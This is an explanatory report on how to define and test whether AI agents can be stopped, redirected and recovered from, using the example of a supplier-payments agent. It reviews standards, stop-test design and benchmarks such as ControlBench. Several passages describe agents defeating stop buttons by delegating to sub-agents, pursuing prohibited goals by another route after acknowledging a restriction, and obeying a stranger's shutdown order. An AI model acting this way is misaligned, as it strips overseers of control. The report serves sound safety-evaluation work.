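# Measuring the Controllability and Recoverability of Advanced AI Systems

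## What controllability, recoverability and stability mean

Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can stop, redirect, constrain or overrule an AI system in the time available. Recoverability is the degree to which they can return the system and its effects to an acceptable state after a failure or a stop. Stability is the tendency of the system's behaviour to stay within set bounds, or return to them, after a disturbance. Engineers have long used these terms for boilers, aircraft and databases. The terms are newer for systems built on language models, and their definitions vary.

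A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network a great deal of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on chosen examples or on ratings of the model's answers, and it turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment system. Ordinary software runs whichever tool the model's output specifies, feeds the result back to the model as text, and repeats.

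Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent takes an invoice from a mailbox, checks it against the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details, sends the payment and records it in the ledger. It pays 40 invoices an hour. When the queue grows, it can hand work to sub-agents. These are further runs of the same model, which it starts with written instructions and access to the same tools. The accounts staff can press a stop button or ask the bank to withdraw the agent's access.

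### Each property without the other two

In the first case, the stop button halts the agent and all its sub-agents within a second. But the payments are instant transfers that the bank will not reverse, and an invoice in an unfamiliar layout is enough to make the agent act wrongly. This agent is controllable but neither recoverable nor stable.

Now give the agent a humbler job, keeping the supplier address book up to date. On a bad night it rewrites entries at random, and the stop command never reaches the sub-agents. In the morning the staff load the previous evening's copy and lose ten minutes. They had no control over the agent while it ran, and its behaviour was anything but stable, yet they recovered everything. (One could call loading the old copy a late way of overruling the agent. The useful distinction is between acting on a course of action under way and repairing what it left behind.)

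An agent can be stable without being controllable or recoverable. It might pay invoices consistently despite odd layouts, network faults and a change of currency, yet have a stop button that doesn't work and make transfers that can't be reversed. Such an agent would look excellent in ordinary use. Stability can also work against control. A correction from the accounts staff is another disturbance to the system, so an agent that returns to its old behaviour after every disturbance will also return to it after a correction. It therefore matters who sets the bounds of stable behaviour and whether they include obeying a stop command.

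### A state, an input and a heated room

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, has exact versions of these ideas. It describes a system by its state x, the numbers that fix how the system will respond next; by an input u, which somebody chooses; and by a disturbance d, which nobody chooses. A rule f then gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

The reachable set contains every state that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce from the current state within a given time. A system is controllable in the full textbook sense if, given enough time, that set includes every state. It is stable around a region if its state returns there by itself after a disturbance pushes it out.

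Take a room with the air outside at 10 °C. Each hour the room loses a fifth of the gap between its own temperature T and the outside air, and the heater adds u degrees, with a dial that runs from 0 to 3:

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 2 + u(t)

Whether someone "can control" a room's temperature can only be answered for a given target and deadline. With the heating dial at 2, a room at 20 °C stays at 20 °C. After one hour, it could be anywhere from 18 °C (dial at 0) to 21 °C (dial at 3), and after two hours, anywhere from 16.4 to 21.8 °C. Reaching 22 °C takes three hours, and 30 °C is impossible because the room levels off at 25 °C on full heat.

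Suppose somebody opens a window until the room falls to 15 °C, shuts it, and leaves the dial at 2. The gap to 20 °C shrinks by a fifth each hour, from 5 degrees to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. After eight hours the room is back within a degree of its original temperature, and it is stable in the sense that it recovers without anyone touching the dial. If somebody turns the dial up to 3, the room gets there in three hours, which is an example of control used for recovery. A room can also be controllable without being stable. If the gap were multiplied by 1.1 each hour instead of 0.8, it would grow by a tenth every hour, but a person at the dial could still hold the room steady as long as the gap stayed small enough for the heater to cancel.

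Recoverability is not one of the standard terms here, but we can call a system recoverable if some permitted input can still bring it from the state the failure left behind to the acceptable region. If a colder night bursts a pipe, the heater can bring the air back to 20 °C, but the system is not recoverable, because the state that matters includes the pipe, which the heater cannot repair.

None of this carries over directly to a language model. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that control theory starts from explicit equations, whereas a trained network's rule is implicit in its weights. In the room, the state is one number on a thermometer and the goal is one number on a dial. A developer can print out every weight and intermediate value of a model, but nobody can reliably say which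 of them show that it is about to pay the same invoice twice. The goal is no easier to find, since overseers have to infer it from behaviour. Disturbances also have no natural scale. One reworded invoice is not obviously a larger disturbance than another, so a claim of stability means little until somebody lists the disturbances it covers.

Ullrich and colleagues try to rebuild the theory for learned systems. They call an AI system dynamic when its statistical relation between input and output changes over time through an internal memory h, which each new input X updates: h(t+1) = g(h(t), X(t)). An ordinary transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is not dynamic in this sense, because its response depends on the input it receives and not on its earlier use. The payments agent as a whole arguably does have a memory, even though the model alone does not, because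 its ledger, notes and instructions to sub-agents persist from one step to the next and change what the model does.

Measurement therefore mostly has to rely on what can be observed from outside the system. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) distinguishes state controllability (steering a system's inner condition) from output controllability (steering its outputs), and treats output controllability as the usual aim. It adds that state controllability is impossible without observability, the ability to work out the inner state from inputs and outputs. This is too strong as a statement of textbook linear theory, in which the two conditions are mathematical duals but a system can meet one and fail the other. For example, a heater can bring a room to 20 °C with no thermometer in it. The person turning the dial just cannot tell how close the room is to that temperature,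 and someone steering a model has the same practical problem with its inner state.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC work around this by letting designers choose the states. Their technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and have a defined way to enter it. For the payments agent, the states might be waiting, checking an invoice, payment sent but not yet in the ledger, and halted. Identifying these states doesn't require looking inside the model. The list also shows that stopping the agent between payment and ledger entry leaves a paid invoice that looks unpaid.

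### The definitions in use

Brcic and Yampolskiy treat control as a relation between two systems: A controls B when A can influence B to bring about the states that A wants. They define their other terms by reference to the same set of wanted states. Stability is an intrinsic tendency to return to the set after a perturbation, and robustness is staying inside it despite perturbations. A catastrophic outcome is any state from which return is impossible, which is the closest they come to defining "unrecoverable". The definition of stability at the start of this section covers both their stability and their robustness.

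ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines stability differently, as the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a specified period, within a tolerance that the business can set. This definition does not depend on what anyone wants the system to do, so an agent that pays every invoice twice, day after day, is stable under it but unstable under Brcic and Yampolskiy's. TS 8200 handles the difference with a separate category of safe states. It classifies every uncertain state as unsafe, which is a demanding rule for systems that nobody can fully interpret.

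What should happen when a person gives an order? Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control by the response of a self-driving car to "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
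- Under delegated control it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The same ladder fits the payments agent. Told to stop, it might freeze with a payment half recorded. It might finish that entry and then halt. It might guess that somebody has spotted a duplicate, and hold back that one supplier's payment while it goes on paying the rest. Or it might have been deciding for itself all along when payments should pause. The third response is the hardest to score in a stop test, because the agent may have read the staff's intention correctly but is still sending money after an order to stop. Yampolskiy does not recommend the literal end of the ladder, given how ambiguous and contradictory human orders can be. He also argues that no type offers both control and safety, which is part of the wider case that control is impossible.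 For measurement, testers have to state which type they expect before they count anything as a failure.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, are less interested in interpretation than in authority. For them a controllable system is one that explicit control signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain while it runs, and that remains as useful as before when no such signal is present. The second half of the definition matters, since otherwise a system that never does anything would score perfectly. They ask for five properties:

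- Authority: higher-priority signals win over the task.
- Interruptibility: a stop takes effect in time.
- Runtime enforceability: limits bind during use, and do not rest on habits from training.
- Persistence: a restriction survives a long task and attempts to get round it.
- Auditability: logs let people check afterwards what happened.

"Measuring the Controllability and Recoverability of Advanced AI Systems" sets a strict standard for interruptibility. A polite refusal does not count if the work continues through other tool calls or through delegation, such as to the payments agent's sub-agents. The paper's benchmark, ControlBench, provides some evidence that current agents fall short.

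ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines controllability more plainly, as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. The system must be able to show its states to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state in which it cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The listed causes include interrupted communication, so a broken network link could lead to loss of control even if the system does not resist its controller.

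An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), splits the idea in two. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. The split makes sense for the payments agent, where a clerk who queries an invoice and an administrator who cuts off bank access need different things. A related specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), places user controllability under usability, intervenability under security and recoverability under reliability, which in many organisations would fall to three separate teams. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European version of a draft second edition of 25059, keeps user controllability and intervenability as separate headings. Its consultation closed in March 2026.

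These definitions differ on timing. Standard 25059 includes timeliness in both of its terms, and Li and colleagues require timely interruption. Brcic and Yampolskiy set no deadline. The TS 8200 definition has none either, although its introduction mentions the need for handovers of control within reasonable time. Definitions without a time limit don't distinguish between a stop that takes a minute to work and one that takes an hour, even though at 40 payments an hour the slower stop would let about 40 payments through.

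The larger disagreement is over what controllability is a property of. Yampolskiy's four types are distinguished by how the machine interprets an order, so control looks like a feature of the machine. Li and colleagues attach it to the deployed system, and they want a separate layer of software between the model and its tools to enforce control. ISO/IEC TS 8200 goes further, stating that an AI system does not control itself and describing a controllable one as a "system of systems", in which one part realises the AI and another realises the control. The controller may be a human or another external agent, so a person is not required. ISO/IEC 25059, by contrast, includes the user and the operator in its definitions, so a system scores lower if its operator is asleep or lacks the password.

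The case for counting the whole arrangement seems to me too strong to resist.

Controllability depends on how a model is deployed as well as on the model itself. Suppose two companies run the same payments model. In one, the agent has its own bank credential, which a clerk can revoke in ten seconds. In the other, the agent shares a credential with payroll, and nobody dares revoke it in the last week of the month. The first agent is easier to control, even though the weights are identical. The model still matters, since one that hands its queue to sub-agents just before it halts will defeat a stop button that worked well with its predecessor. A controllability figure should therefore be reported with the software, permissions and people involved, as well as the model.

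### Alignment, corrigibility and containment

Alignment concerns what a system tends to do when left to itself. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version by Worley: a machine A is aligned with a human H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

Here U is a utility function, which assigns a number to how much each party values an outcome. The formula means that whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the machine. It has no input u, so it cannot represent an order. An agent could therefore share the company's preferences about every invoice and still have no working stop button, while effective controls could restrain an agent with poor preferences. Li and colleagues argue that controllability matters most when the default behaviour is unsafe or in dispute, because nobody can rely on alignment then. This is a reasonable answer to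 the objection that a well-aligned agent would defer to its overseers anyway and that failures of control are only unfinished alignment. Better alignment would still make the controls easier to build, though, because the agent would resist them less.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. It is a property of the model and one of several components of controllability. For example, a perfectly corrigible agent that makes payments for a bank will keep paying if the stop signal never reaches it, while an agent that would resist a stop is still controllable to a degree if the bank can cut off its access. So if an agent halts cleanly after staff revoke its credential, the test provides evidence about the credential but not about the agent's disposition.

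Containment limits in advance what a system can reach, for instance by running it on an isolated network or capping its daily payments. Yampolskiy groups restricted environments with shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as capability control, in contrast to motivational control, which aims to build a system that has no goal of causing harm. In operation, a cap works even when nobody is monitoring the system, whereas a shut-off needs a person or program to notice a problem and act. If the company caps the agent's payments at €50,000 a day, it limits the direct loss per day, but the cap gives it no way to stop the agent at €2,000.

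## Deciding what to measure and how much time there is to act

Before a company tests how quickly it can stop an AI agent, it should decide what counts as the system. Suppose a payments agent halts one second after a clerk presses the stop button, but its last sub-agent runs for another four minutes. The company could report a stop time of one second or about four minutes, depending on whether it counts the sub-agents. It should choose before the test, when it doesn't yet know which definition will give the better result. It also has to decide who may press the button, which ways of stopping the agent count, and what result would be a failure.

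### Where the system ends

A model cannot pay anybody without the software around it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) therefore concludes in *The Law of Stop* that, whatever the model outputs, people can stop the system at the program that holds the credentials. They can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection. Perez uses "system" to mean the model and program together.

The measurement boundary has to include everything that could continue the harmful action after the stop. For the payments agent, this means the model, the program, the bank credential, every sub-agent and any second copy that the company starts on busy days. It also includes things that aren't running. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. If the payments agent scheduled six payments for Friday and staff stop it on Wednesday, the bank will still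 make them.

A boundary can also be too wide. The company can't run tests on its bank, so it would do better to leave the bank outside the boundary and write down what it assumes about the bank, for instance that a revoked credential stops working within a minute.

Testers should then report results separately for each intervention: a spoken or typed instruction, the stop button, and the revoked credential. In a pooled success rate, successful credential revocations would hide an agent's failure to follow instructions. Testers should also include automatic stops, which don't require a person to act. For example, some aircraft have flight-control software that overrides the crew.

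### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice and that the button is only one part of it. He breaks the practice into four dimensions:

- Technical affordances: what people can interrupt, at which point, how quickly, and with what risk of collateral harm.
- Interruption authority: who may stop the system, under what conditions, and against whose objection.
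- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in calling for a stop or contesting one.

The last two, trigger and standing, are easy to confuse. A duplicate payment in the ledger is a trigger. If a supplier calls to say she was paid twice, that raises a question of standing, because she may be the first to know and the company may have no procedure for accepting her report.

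Perez's example is a June 2026 order in which the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The technical means of stopping access existed, but they were much less selective than the order required. Authority, evidence and standing were all in dispute.

He then compares four kinds of stop, which he calls paradigms:

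| Paradigm | What people can stop | Who may stop it | What evidence justifies it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The plant, in stages, because an abrupt stop is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
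| Railway | Trains, through cords, brakes and signals that need coordination | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can also check it | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Separate parts, none of which halts the whole | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the system may corrupt | Split between developer, deployer and user |

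Testing only an escalator's emergency stop button misses an important delay, which is the time people take to use it. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders walked past a trapped man for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man later died. The transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. Two events are weak evidence that the campaign worked.

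Cutting the power to a process plant can let heat and pressure escape, so operators have to shut it down in a fixed order. The payments agent has a mild version of this problem when it is stopped after making a payment but before recording it in the ledger. In a plant, the person who sees a hazard may also lack the power to act on it. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. On a railway, the alarm has to travel further, from the passenger to the driver and then to the controllers who manage the trains behind.

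Perez argues that agentic AI is different because a capable agent can model the stop mechanism and act to defeat it, whereas a train resists only through momentum. But his bottom row, where nobody can halt the whole system, describes the hard case, in which the agent also works through a cloud provider's tools and other firms' services. If one company holds the only bank credential, the claim is too strong, because one clerk with the right password can stop every payment.

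Stop tests should include commands from people without authority and count obeying them as a failure. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger it mistook for its owner. A tester who counted only refusals as failures would score that agent as perfectly obedient.

Who has to provide all this? The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report on agents that divides the work. Its definition of interruptibility covers reversing an agent's actions as well as pausing, redirecting and stopping it, and requires that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms. The duties fall as follows:

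- Developers build the mechanisms, outside the agent's reasoning loop, with steps that run from slowing the agent down through isolation to full termination.
- Deployers decide how serious an anomaly must be before someone intervenes.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs reverses its effects when necessary. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

A separate principle for sub-agents makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that distributes work among agents) responsible for oversight along the whole chain. Another principle requires monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports.

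This division of responsibility is reasonable, and it answers some questions that most laws leave open, according to Perez's survey. But it makes no one responsible for the total time. Even if the developer supplies a one-second stop, the company chooses a sensible threshold and the platform offers a good recall tool, the three together could still be too slow. The deployer is best placed to add up the times, since it knows its own staff and can ask the others for their figures.

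### What outcome counts as failure

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and halting the harmful process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones up again, so persistence leaves out the repair work that recoverability covers. The axes give three degrees:

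- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of those 12 end in extinction. The threshold between the Deviation and Bounded degrees is about $1.4 billion in economic loss. This is the $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data in a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues for different legal obligations at each degree, because treating all degrees alike invites overreaction to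 minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

As a measuring instrument the scheme has a flaw. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, and plot the same estimate on each:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The denominator gives a loss of $550 trillion a score of 100. A loss of $50,000 scores 32, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. Severity and persistence both use this scale, so an agent that nobody could stop but that wasted only small sums would get a low score for persistence, even though its persistence is what makes it alarming. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect and the boundaries inexact.

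The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades evidence, rather than damage, on a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs such as deception or avoiding shutdown appear only in research or controlled evaluations. At level 3, they appear in several production incidents with a consistent pattern, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. These levels are more useful to a government monitoring the whole field than to a company testing one agent.

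Almost anything the payments agent could do counts as Deviation, so the company needs a more specific criterion of its own. An obvious one is a wrong payment that the company can no longer recall. This criterion is useful because it also sets a deadline for acting, which is the last moment the payment can be recalled.

### Finding interventions that go missing or come late

Once the company has defined failure, it can work backwards to the interventions that would prevent it. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on an accident model called STAMP. They draw the system as a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and sensors report back. In this model, an accident happens when the loop fails to keep the process within its safety limits, which can occur even when every component works as designed.

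Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draws the control loops, asks of each control action how it could be unsafe, and then looks for causes. For the payments agent, the loss is money beyond recall, the hazardous state is an agent with bank access that is paying the wrong accounts, and one control action is to revoke that access. It can be unsafe in four ways:

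- It is missing. The alert went to someone on holiday, and nobody revokes anything.
- It is unnecessary. A clerk revokes access over a false alarm, and suppliers go unpaid.
- It comes at the wrong time, after the bank has stopped accepting recalls.
- It lasts for the wrong time. Staff restore access in the morning while a sub-agent still has the bad instructions.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that timing and duration could be particularly hard to get right, because an AI system can act so much faster than its human controllers. A controller who is too slow to react has to predict what the system will do, and may do so badly if the system is complex. In their invented example, an intelligence agency uses an agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The delays are partly technical, such as testing and release cycles, and partly organisational, such as approvals. In another branch of the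 analysis, staff don't correct the agent's mistakes because they have come to depend on it. Neither the approvals nor the dependence would show up in a test that timed only the technical stop.

The method is not guaranteed to find every hazard, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with alternatives. They also exclude interactions between several agents. This is a gap for the payments agent, because the analyst would need a loop for each sub-agent and the agent can start new sub-agents after the analysis is finished.

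### The timing condition

Let the harmful course of action start at time zero. A person or program has to detect it, someone has to decide to intervene, they have to carry out the intervention, and its effect has to reach every part of the system. Each stage waits for the one before, so the times add up, and the intervention succeeds only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(reach) < T

Here T is the time available to act, which ends when people can no longer prevent or reverse the harm. If the stop signal goes to all parts at once, t(reach) is the time taken by the slowest part. If staff stop the parts one after another, t(reach) is the sum of their times.

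When T is zero, as with instant transfers that no bank will return, a stop triggered only after the harm starts cannot meet the condition. The system has to be controlled before it acts, for example through the human approval that Bengio and colleagues recommend for irreversible steps. Early warning also helps, because it in effect makes t(detect) negative. Perez cites a study in which a monitor caught 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

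Engineers in the process industries use the same inequality. Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the accident it would cause if no protection acted. Sensing the fault, processing the signal and closing the valve must together take less than this time, and a common rule of thumb allows them only half of it. Where an operator could not respond in time, an automatic system takes the plant to a safe state. Many plants are wired so that a loss of power or signal also puts them in a safe state.

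The comparison is imperfect. Physics largely fixes a plant's process safety time, while the agent's T depends on the bank's recall rules, which the bank could change overnight. An agent can also hand out work while it is being stopped, which a reactor cannot do. This lengthens t(reach), so a figure measured on a cooperative agent may be too low for one that resists.

Suppose the bank will recall any payment up to 30 minutes after it is sent. The agent and its sub-agents together make a payment every 90 seconds, and at time zero they start sending every payment to the wrong account. A separate program checks payments against supplier records every 15 minutes and needs 3 minutes to raise an alert. Detection therefore takes about 3 minutes if the fault starts just before a check and about 18 if it starts just after one. The company uses 18 minutes because it wants the condition to hold even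 in the worst case. Revoking the main credential takes 1 minute, and stopping the sub-agents, which have their own bank sessions, takes another 4.

| Stage | Day (minutes) | Night (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 18 | 18 |
| Decide | 5 | 20 |
| Revoke access | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the sub-agents | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 43 |
| Time available | 30 | 30 |

During the day the company has two minutes to spare, which a process engineer would consider far too little. The agent has made 19 wrong payments by then. Staff can still recall them all, but only if they start with the oldest and recall one every 90 seconds, about as fast as the agent made them.

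At night the manager has to wake up, log in and make sense of the alert, and the decision takes 20 minutes. A payment can be recalled for 30 minutes after it leaves, so at minute 43 the payments from the first 13 minutes can no longer be recalled. At 40 payments an hour, that is 13 × 40/60 = 8.7, or about 9 payments.

The other three stages take 23 minutes, so the night-time decision would have to take less than 7. The company could let a night clerk revoke access without asking, or let the checking program suspend payments by itself. A false alarm would then make some suppliers wait a few hours, which is much less harmful than abruptly shutting down a chemical plant. Either change would also make the decision depend less on one person's nerve. Pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, according to figures cited by Perez, although the rules require them to.

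The alternative is to lengthen T. A speed limit and a minimum gap between trains can make a train's braking time good enough, even though, as Perez observes, no rule can shorten it. The company could similarly hold payments overnight and release them in the morning, when someone is awake to look at them.

A single night-time drill could hide the problem. If the fault begins less than two minutes before a check, detection takes under 5 minutes and the whole response fits inside 30. This window covers 2 minutes in every 15, so the night shift would meet its deadline in about one in eight drills started at random.

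## Testing whether a system can be stopped or redirected

In a stop test, testers send an agent a control signal while it is working and record what happens next. They first fix the boundary, the deadline and the list of people with authority, then choose which signals to send and when. They also run comparison trials with no signal, and check what the agent did using records it cannot write to.

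### Running the test

The company with the payments agent would build a copy of its system and connect it to a test bank, so no real money moves. It would send the copy four kinds of signal, because an agent can respond well to one kind and badly to another.

| Signal | Example | The agent yields if |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold all payments until a clerk confirms | Nothing leaves before the confirmation, and work resumes correctly after it |
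| Stop | End the task now | No further payment leaves, from the agent or any sub-agent |
| New instruction | Pay Danish suppliers in kroner from now on | Every later payment to them is in kroner |
| Narrower permission | The limit falls from €5,000 to €500 a payment | No later payment exceeds €500, and the agent does not split a large one into parts |

The testers send each signal at several stages: before the agent opens the first invoice, while it waits for the bank to reply, between a payment and its ledger entry, just after it has handed work to sub-agents, and when one invoice is left. An agent that is waiting for a tool may not receive a message until the tool returns. If the bank takes a minute to reply, a typed stop message can take up to a minute to reach the agent, even if the model always obeys such messages once it receives them.

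Every run with a signal needs a matching run with the same invoices, the same starting data and no signal. Suppose the testers plant an invoice from a suspect supplier and order the agent to stop before it pays. In 100 runs with the order, the agent pays anyway in 20, so the order seems to have worked 80 times. But in 100 runs without the order, the agent pays in only 80, because in the other 20 it rejects the invoice by itself. If p₀ is the share of runs that go ahead without the signal and p₁ the share that go ahead with it, the signal's effect is

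(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75

The order therefore prevented three quarters of the payments that would otherwise have gone out. A second comparison uses a neutral message, such as a note that the office closes at six. If the neutral message halts the agent as often as the stop order does, the agent is reacting to the interruption rather than the order.

The agent may report in its last message that it has stopped, and testers can check this against the test bank's records. They should keep watching the records for some time afterwards, since scheduled payments only show up later.

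### What to record

The failure-to-yield rate is the share of test runs in which the system continues a restricted course of action despite a valid control signal. Testers should leave out runs in which nothing remained to stop. For example, if an agent had already paid its last invoice when the signal arrived, its inactivity afterwards is not evidence that it obeyed.

Time to halt runs from when the signal is sent to the system's last effect on the outside world, and it supplies the last two terms of the timing condition. Averaging only the runs that halted can make the system look quicker to stop than it is. If an agent halts within 2 seconds in 18 of 20 runs, but is still making payments in the other two when the testers give up after 10 minutes, that average is at most 2 seconds. The testers should record the other two runs as "more than 10 minutes" and report them next to the median.

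They also count the actions the agent takes after the signal, and separate those that do further harm from those that clean up. For example, if a payment has already gone out, the agent should probably finish recording it in the ledger, but sending another payment is a failure.

When calculating the share of sub-agents halted, evaluators should count any that the agent starts after the stop signal. If all eight running sub-agents halt, but the agent starts two more a second later and those keep running, the share is 80%, not 100%.

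Finally, the testers measure ordinary performance when nobody sends a signal, because an agent that halts whenever it reads the word "stop" would also halt during ordinary tasks, such as processing an invoice for bus stop signs.

### ControlBench

In May 2026 Li and colleagues published a failure rate for a widely available type of agent, measured on their benchmark, ControlBench. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six computer security categories: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with trusted software components, running unauthorised commands, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules and monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines an objective, a control condition, a restricted behaviour, and a criterion for judging whether the agent carried out that behaviour. Language models generated candidate tasks using known techniques for prompting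 a model to misbehave. Another model filtered the candidates, and human annotators revised them and made the final selection.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model read and write files, run commands and use the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, was the model. Each run took place in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys. Li and colleagues tested the agent alone, then with SafeSkills, a set of publicly available safety add-ons, and then with AutoSkills, a system that selects safety instructions automatically and writes new ones from earlier runs. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the record of each run and labelled it harmful or not. The share of harmful runs was as follows:

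| Tasks | No safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering internal information | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

SafeSkills thus removed about 45 failures out of 567. AutoSkills did no better, even though it learned during the test from runs that the same grader had marked as harmful or nearly so. Li and colleagues also describe agents that acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and then pursued the prohibited goal by another route, but they don't report how often this happened. The grading can catch this behavior because it is based on the agent's actions. A run that ends in a refusal may still count as harmful if the agent had already read a file of credentials.

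Li and colleagues call their figure a failure-to-yield rate, but a harmful run is not necessarily one in which the agent disregarded an order. The grader received the record of the run, the harmful goal, the category and the persuasion technique, but the published list of its inputs does not include the control condition. Under the task selection rules, the control condition can be implicit, so a task can qualify even if nobody tells the agent to stop. None of the six sample tasks contains a stop signal sent while the agent is working. One of them, from the category with the 0.93 failure rate, asks the agent to act as a Linux specialist and read low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, which many administrators would consider routine work.

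ControlBench also lacks matched runs without the control condition, so it cannot show how much harm the condition prevented. If the agent would have acted harmfully in 70% of runs anyway, a rate of 0.63 means that the condition prevented a tenth of the harm. If it would have done so in 95%, the condition prevented a third. The benchmark also includes no ordinary tasks, so it does not test whether the system stays useful, which is half of Li and colleagues' own definition.

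Even the small gain from the safeguards is uncertain, because the test conditions differed. The agent without safeguards was tested on remote machines, with 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the agents with safeguards were tested on local machines, with 10 minutes and five retries. Shorter sessions leave less time to do harm, which might account for part of the five-point difference.

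ControlBench is decent evidence that an agent built on GPT-5.2 often carried out harmful security tasks and that the add-ons helped little. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent would do if someone told it to stop.

### Changing the task midway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, ran matched trials of new instructions but did not test commands to pause or stop. They took 165 tasks from an existing web-browsing benchmark, set on copies of a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's management pages and a map. A program checks whether the agent succeeded.

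For each task, the researchers had a model write an initial request that was wrong or incomplete and a later message that fixed it. The later message was an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which corrects a mistaken one, or a retraction, which withdraws a requirement. The researchers checked by hand that each message was needed. They let the agent work on the initial request, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and judged success against the corrected request. In the matched runs, they did not send the message.

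Their main measure is a success curve:

SR(k) = (1/N) × (number of tasks with τ ≤ k)

Here N is the number of tasks and τ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds, so SR(10) is the share of tasks completed within 10 actions of the message. For all three kinds of change, the curve rises steeply until about 10 actions and then flattens, so an agent that has not adapted by then rarely does later. For additions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, reached about 23% after 30.

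The paired outcomes show why the runs without a message matter. These are the shares of tasks that met the corrected request:

| Change | Opus 4.5, message sent | Opus 4.5, no message | Mistral Large 3, message sent | Mistral Large 3, no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Receiving the message raised Opus's success by 52 percentage points for revisions but only 21 for retractions, because an agent that never received the retraction often satisfied the corrected request anyway. The runs with a message don't show this difference on their own, since in them Opus succeeded about equally often on all three kinds of change.

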